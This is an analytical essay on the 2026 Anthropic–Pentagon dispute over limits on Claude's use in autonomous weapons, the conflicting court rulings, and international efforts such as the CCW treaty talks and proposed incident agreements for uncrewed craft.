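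Amodei's statement gives no error rate at which the company would lift its limit. People also pick wrong targets, and a model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time might do better than a tired crew. Without a threshold or a comparison with people, it is hard to tell when the reliability argument would stop applying. Anthropic also told the Pentagon's lawyers and the court that dropping limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values", and better models might not remove that objection.

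### What the government argued

The government's first argument was that Anthropic should not control military decisions. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Both posts contained insults, but the argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, while the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. The people who bear that responsibility can reasonably want the authority too. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right not to supply Claude for two purposes.

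The second argument was that a supplier is a risk if it can alter or withhold a model in wartime. Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because an officer with 40 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile has no time to call a company.

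Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

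Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a model that a mission depends on.

The second argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might train something unwanted into a later version and the tests might miss it. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the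 Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. That is true of every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others.

The Pentagon also said that it did not want to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". A buyer can still object to a clause it never expects to breach, because its lawyers would have to argue about borderline cases. However, Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's claim that the Pentagon's last offer contained wording that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will". If that is accurate, the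 Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using Anthropic's AI in such weapons.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI says it also has a red line against its models directing autonomous weapons. The company provides the models only through the cloud, not on computers aboard a drone or vehicle, and runs its own programs, called classifiers, to check whether a use crosses its red lines.

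Elon Musk's company xAI was another alternative. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok model on classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

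In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". That seems too harsh, because OpenAI can check how the military uses its models and Anthropic could not. But permission that depends on existing law and protocols expands if the Pentagon loosens the protocols, whereas Anthropic's limit could have changed only with Anthropic's agreement.

OpenAI's arrangement also casts doubt on the Pentagon's stated fear. OpenAI runs a cloud service and updates its classifiers, so it is better placed to interrupt a military operation than a company that hands over a finished model, as Anthropic offered to do. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and excluded Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal of the contract term probably mattered more than its technical access.

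### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Washington decision in detail.

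| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
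| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The courts could reach opposite results on the designations partly because the 2018 law is broader. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought officials could not have seriously feared sabotage, since Hegseth had just threatened to compel Anthropic to work for the military and Michael was still negotiating after the designation. The government also later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

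Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic still shaped how Claude worked, even if its intentions were noble. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, but Katsas answered that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic trains its preferences into each one. He found the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during important operations deeply sobering.

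Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Her reading seems more natural, because a supplier that announces its limits before signing lets the buyer go elsewhere, while a saboteur does not. The majority's strongest counterargument is that a model that fails during a battle does the same damage whatever its maker intended.

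On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026 the full court does not appear to have decided, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

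### Where a language model fits in a weapon

Language models are more useful in the software that plans and directs attacks than inside a drone. The last column of the table gives the most likely interpretation of Anthropic's limit.

| Task | What a language model could do | Does the limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence | Summarise reports and suggest likely targets | No, if people choose the targets |
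| Planning attacks | Match drones to targets and set the timing | Only if nobody approves the attacks |
| Directing a group of drones | Turn a general order into commands and reassign drones in flight | Yes, if it can pick new targets by itself |
| Recognising and following a target | Very little, because a small vision model does this | No |
| Writing a drone's software | Write and test code before the drone flies | Unclear |

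The drones in Ukraine recognise and follow targets with small vision models, which can be thousands of times smaller than a large language model and run on a cheap computer aboard the drone. A drone that relied on a language model in a data centre would need a radio link, which jamming can cut. If it flew at 20 metres a second and had to wait two seconds for an answer, it would travel 40 metres before receiving it.

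Drone makers can train these vision models themselves or adapt free ones, so there may be no supplier able to refuse. Anthropic's clause would not have affected the Harpy or the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, or even an American copy of either. A compact language model could run on board, but it would do little to help a drone steer into a truck.

The clause also does not address nominal approval, in which a person approves each attack with little checking. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Several teams could have shared the work, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But as long as a person approved every attack, the campaign complied with the limit, even if the checking was cursory. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck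 a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Claude has not been shown to have had any part in that error. A person who approves a target from the same outdated record is unlikely to catch such a mistake.

### What a contract clause can stop

A contract clause prohibiting use in fully autonomous weapons works best when the buyer intends to honor it. If a project office wanted Claude to assign targets to drones without human approval, its lawyers would probably tell it to choose another model or ask Anthropic for an exception. Either way, somebody would have to raise the issue before the system was built. The clause also gives the supplier grounds to end the contract after a breach.

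Anthropic's refusal is a much weaker safeguard against a buyer that breaks it quietly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy a "purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Training might lead the model to refuse some requests, but a request to rank 12 vehicles by military importance looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer or a drone launcher.

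Anthropic would therefore have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist, and the operations involved are usually secret. Asking questions is also risky, since Michael cited the Venezuela episode as a reason to distrust the company.

OpenAI's classifiers are more likely to detect a breach, but they also give a company some control over a system in wartime use, which the government says it fears. Government inspectors with security clearances could instead read the risk scores and report breaches to Congress and the supplier, without the power to switch anything off. The supplier would then know whether the military was following the contract, and commanders would not have to worry about a company interrupting an operation.

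A limit in a vendor's contract no longer applies once the buyer changes vendor. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so the clause could at most have delayed a project that depended on Claude. If five companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of insisting on such a limit, the chance that all five would insist would be about 17 per cent. The Pentagon needs only one company to supply a model without the limit. The designation probably makes companies less likely to insist. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, and Henderson warned that its replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same treatment.

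A law would bind every vendor and answer the objection that a company should not make this decision. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would cover the planning software where language models matter most, but neither the bill nor the directive defines the phrase.

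## Treaty talks and agreements to prevent incidents

An act of Congress can bind American forces and their suppliers, but not those of Russia or China. Governments have considered two kinds of international agreement. One is a treaty that would ban weapons without human control or limit them. Under the other, states would keep these weapons but try to stop accidents between them from escalating into war. Diplomats have spent most of their time on the treaty, but in November 2026 they could not agree to start negotiating one.

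### The convention and its consensus rule

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the November conference and its documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

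The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. If each party had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72 per cent. The rule's advantage is that the major military powers stay in the talks, because nobody can outvote them.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish early, preferably before the end of 2025. The group took the full three years.

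### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC published the best-known proposal for a treaty in 2021. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable ones, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- those that target people directly.

All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

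Under these rules, a warship could keep its Phalanx gun. A drone could search for and attack tanks, even with crews inside, along a stretch of front line with no civilians. It could not do the same with trucks, because a truck becomes a military object only when an army uses it, and it could not attack everything that moves in a given area.

The ICRC's case for the ban on targeting people does not depend on error rates. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Anthropic's main public objection, by contrast, was that current models are unreliable.

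The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Software that keeps learning after activation would clearly fall under it. But most targeting software is predictable on average and unpredictable in a particular case. If a drone mistakes one civilian truck in 10,000 for a launcher, its commander can estimate how many mistakes to expect but can't predict which truck it will hit. A treaty would need a threshold for unpredictability, or at least an agreed kind of test.

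### The draft text of 2026

The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The final version, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. It would therefore normally not cover a drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot has marked. The US directive likewise classes such a drone as semi-autonomous.

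States should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and suitably limit the types of target and the operation's scale, duration and area. They should be able to stop or disable the weapon as far as possible, and they should guard against biased data and automation bias. They cannot shift responsibility to a machine.

These are close to the ICRC's categories, but without its prohibitions. "As far as possible" is also a lenient standard, since the maker of a drone built to fly without a radio link could argue that it was never possible to stop it in flight. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. It also noted that the ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite wide support.

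Campaigners had criticised earlier drafts too. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the section on weapons reviews introduced them as something states do "in addition to their legal obligations". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons, and the phrase made those reviews sound optional.

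Support for the text grew nonetheless. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. They met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals for what the experts should do next.

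| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 over two years |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 50 over five years |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 20 over two years |

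The seven countries wanted the negotiators to start from the September text and settle the rest as they went, and did not ask for any particular prohibition (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a mandate with an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

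Most states wanted a binding treaty. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots gave its count in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a broader category.

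In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States described "producing an instrument" as the ultimate goal of the experts' work. In its paper for the conference, it argued that a non-binding instrument is easier to revise as technology changes and that states can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

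The point about revision is partly convincing, because a treaty with a bad definition can outlast the weapons it was written for. The 1907 rules on contact mines, for example, did not cover the influence mines that followed. The claim that no new limits are needed is less convincing. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but neither it nor the US directive sets a maximum time or area for a weapon that searches for targets by itself.

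Russia also argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It influenced the conference mainly through procedure, by objecting to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. The source is a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the details are corridor talk. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the core of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, under the text, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia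 reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

### What the mandate says and leaves open

The diplomats announced their compromise at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, although the conference was due to close on Friday and some reports give that date. Accounts of the agreement also differ in tone. NPR described it as an agreement to start discussing options, while the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

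The adopted final document, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, supports a reading between those two. The experts were previously asked to list elements for an instrument, and must now write one. It is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to these weapons and how states should put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether that law needs further development. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028.

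The mandate requires the experts to recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol but does not have to be. The mandate does not require any prohibition. Because the experts must adopt their report by consensus, the governments that rejected the word "negotiate" can also reject a protocol in 2028. The adopted timetable has fewer meeting days than any of the three proposals, which suits a short restatement of existing law better than a treaty with new limits.

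António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW. Governments frustrated by its consensus rule did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They agreed strong rules quickly, but without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could draw support from the 163 governments that voted for talks in October, though voting for talks is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

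### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The other approach has a Cold War model. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes played chicken. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or what weapons they carried. It told captains and pilots how to behave:

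- Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of the other side's formations, and signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by.
- They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Aircraft could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each side had to give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft.
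- Naval attachés passed on information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to go through them.

Serious incidents became less common, and the yearly meetings continued even when relations were bad, including in the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement's effect is hard to separate from that of the wider thaw of the 1970s. The agreement also could not prevent a deliberate clash. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

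### An agreement for uncrewed craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report. The agreement would be a confidence-building measure, an arrangement between states that lowers the risk that they misread each other.

Governments can't simply apply the 1972 text to drones. It defines aircraft as "manned" and a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, so an uncrewed boat or plane falls outside it. Some of its rules also need a person to interpret them. Pilots, for example, had to approach the other side's ships with "the greatest caution and prudence", an instruction that a program cannot interpret. The negotiators left out fixed minimum distances because the two sides disagreed about them, but an agreement for autonomous craft would need specific distances and speeds that programmers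 can write into software.

**Notice of exercises** applies to drones almost unchanged, and planners could load the announced areas into a drone's map as places to avoid. Hotlines staffed by duty officers who can reach the people running the drones would do the naval attachés' work faster, but a hotline is useful only if somebody has orders to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

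Ships already show particular lights when they are fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre. A new light or radio code could tell nearby captains that a craft is uncrewed and that nobody on board will answer the radio. But it would also show others which craft they can seize or sink without killing anyone. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. Navies might accept the signal in peacetime and switch it off in a war.

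States could also agree on exclusion zones, such as a disputed island or a busy strait, that autonomous weapons may not enter. The most ambitious rule would cover returning fire. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre suggested that autonomous weapons should fire only if fired upon, and that their reply should be limited and proportionate. Like a circuit breaker, this rule would limit how much each reply can escalate an exchange of fire, but both sides would set the limit by agreement.

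No governments appear to have begun negotiating such an agreement.

### An encounter between two uncrewed boats

Suppose countries A and B both patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. A boat from each side detects the other six kilometres away. Each is heading towards the other at 15 metres a second, so the gap closes by 30 metres every second. Both boats treat any unidentified vessel that comes within one kilometre at speed as an attacker.

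Without an agreement, they reach that distance after 167 seconds. B's boat fires first and sinks A's. A second boat from A is nearby, with orders to attack both the source of any fire and the ship controlling it. It launches missiles at B's crewed control ship, 20 kilometres away, and they arrive 80 seconds later. Sailors are dead about four minutes after the boats first detected each other. B's government sees an attack on a crewed warship, and A's government sees the unprovoked sinking of a patrol boat.

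Now suppose the two countries have an agreement. A announced an exercise in the area four days earlier, so B's boat should not be there, but a navigation fault has taken it off course. At six kilometres, both boats transmit the code for uncrewed craft, which alerts the duty officers on each side. At three kilometres, both slow to five metres a second, as the agreement requires. They now need five minutes to come within a kilometre of each other, which gives the officers time to talk. B's officer admits the fault. If jamming stops B from turning its boat away, A can move its own.

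If B's boat fires anyway, the rule on returning fire lets A's second boat shoot only at the boat that fired. An attack on the crewed ship needs an officer's approval. Each side might lose a boat, but nobody dies, and the two navies can discuss the incident at their next annual meeting.

The agreement works here because neither side wanted a fight. If B had sent its boat to test A's defences, the slow approach would have given B five minutes to study them. B could also put commandos on a boat that transmits the uncrewed code. Most of these rules would be useless once a war began, and they would not have protected the three people a Russian drone killed in Zaporizhzhia.

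### The 2023 political declaration

The United States has preferred a non-binding list of good practices. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the principles drew on the Pentagon's own policies and covered all military uses of AI, not only weapons.

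States that endorse the declaration say they will review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and train people to recognise automation bias. They also say they will test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The first version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version did not.

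By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Russia and China, whose drones American forces would be most likely to meet, had not. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn, but it has shown less interest in such texts since then. At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, in the same series as the one in The Hague, only 35 of 85 countries signed a new set of principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

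The declaration is probably most useful for helping smaller militaries write their first policies. It includes no procedure for encounters at sea and no way to check whether anyone follows it.

### Checking whether a person approved the attack

Both approaches face the problem that a drone's setting, not its hardware, often determines whether a person has to approve its attacks. Suppose a country with 1,000 drones illegally alters 5 per cent of them. If the alteration were a piece of hardware, inspectors who opened 20 drones at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If it were a program that crews loaded the night before an attack, inspectors would find nothing beforehand, however many drones they opened.

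Reading a weapon's code would help inspectors only if the weapon later runs the same code, and governments guard targeting software closely because an enemy who understood it could fool it. Keeping records of attacks is more promising. In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep a sealed record of every attack, including evidence that an operator took the decision. A state would compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and deposit it with an international body. If someone disputed an attack, the state would hand over the record, and inspectors would check it against the fingerprint. They could detect any change made to the record since the deposit, and the state would reveal its secrets only for the attacks in dispute.

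This can prove that an operator's key approved the attack at a certain time, but not that the operator looked at the target or that a person, rather than software, pressed the button. A government at war might also stop depositing fingerprints.

Other rules are easier to check, because they concern what a weapon does and where.

| Rule | What outsiders could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
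| A person approves each attack | Sealed records | Let software give the approval |
| The weapon searches for a limited time | Size of the battery or fuel tank, radar tracks | Fit a larger tank after the inspection |
| The weapon stays in a declared area | Wreckage, radar tracks | Blame jamming |
| The weapon does not target people | Code from captured drones, the pattern of casualties | Encrypt the code |
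| Uncrewed craft identify themselves | Any ship nearby can receive the signal | Put a crew on board |

The incidents agreement is easier to verify than a ban on weapons without human control, because a captain can see whether a boat slows down at three kilometres without knowing how its software works. The ICRC's limits on time and area fall between the two. A drone with a 40-minute battery cannot search for eight hours, whatever its software does, so treaty writers could limit battery capacity as well as software.

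### Would a ban bind only the scrupulous?

Opponents of a treaty argue that dishonest states would secretly keep the banned mode while honest ones obeyed. Breaking Defense described this as an American worry in 2023. A treaty might hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses only in the countries that comply.

The landmine treaty gives this argument some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave it. They border Russia, which never joined, and concluded that it was too dangerous to be the only side without mines. A country in the same position would find it hard to give up drones that still work under jamming.

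Supporters reply that states have kept to limits they could not fully verify. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have adopted such weapons. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because few generals wanted blinding lasers and autonomous drones are far more useful.

A better reply is that widespread cheating is likely to be discovered. Suppose that each attack by a banned drone has a 2 per cent chance of leaving proof, such as an intact computer with readable code. A state that used the drone once would almost certainly escape detection, but after 200 attacks there would be about a 98 per cent chance that investigators had found proof. Drones are valuable mainly in large numbers, so a rule that states could break only rarely without being caught would still prevent most of the harm. But proof does not stop an attacker that is willing to accept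 condemnation, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that Russia often is.

How much a military gives up by complying also depends on the rule. If a person had to approve every attack, its ships could not defend themselves against several fast missiles at once, and it would suffer badly if its enemy cheated. A ban only on drones that select people as targets would still let it attack tanks, launchers and radars. In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was already concentrating on equipment targets, though no treaty required it to and its enemy was under no such limit.
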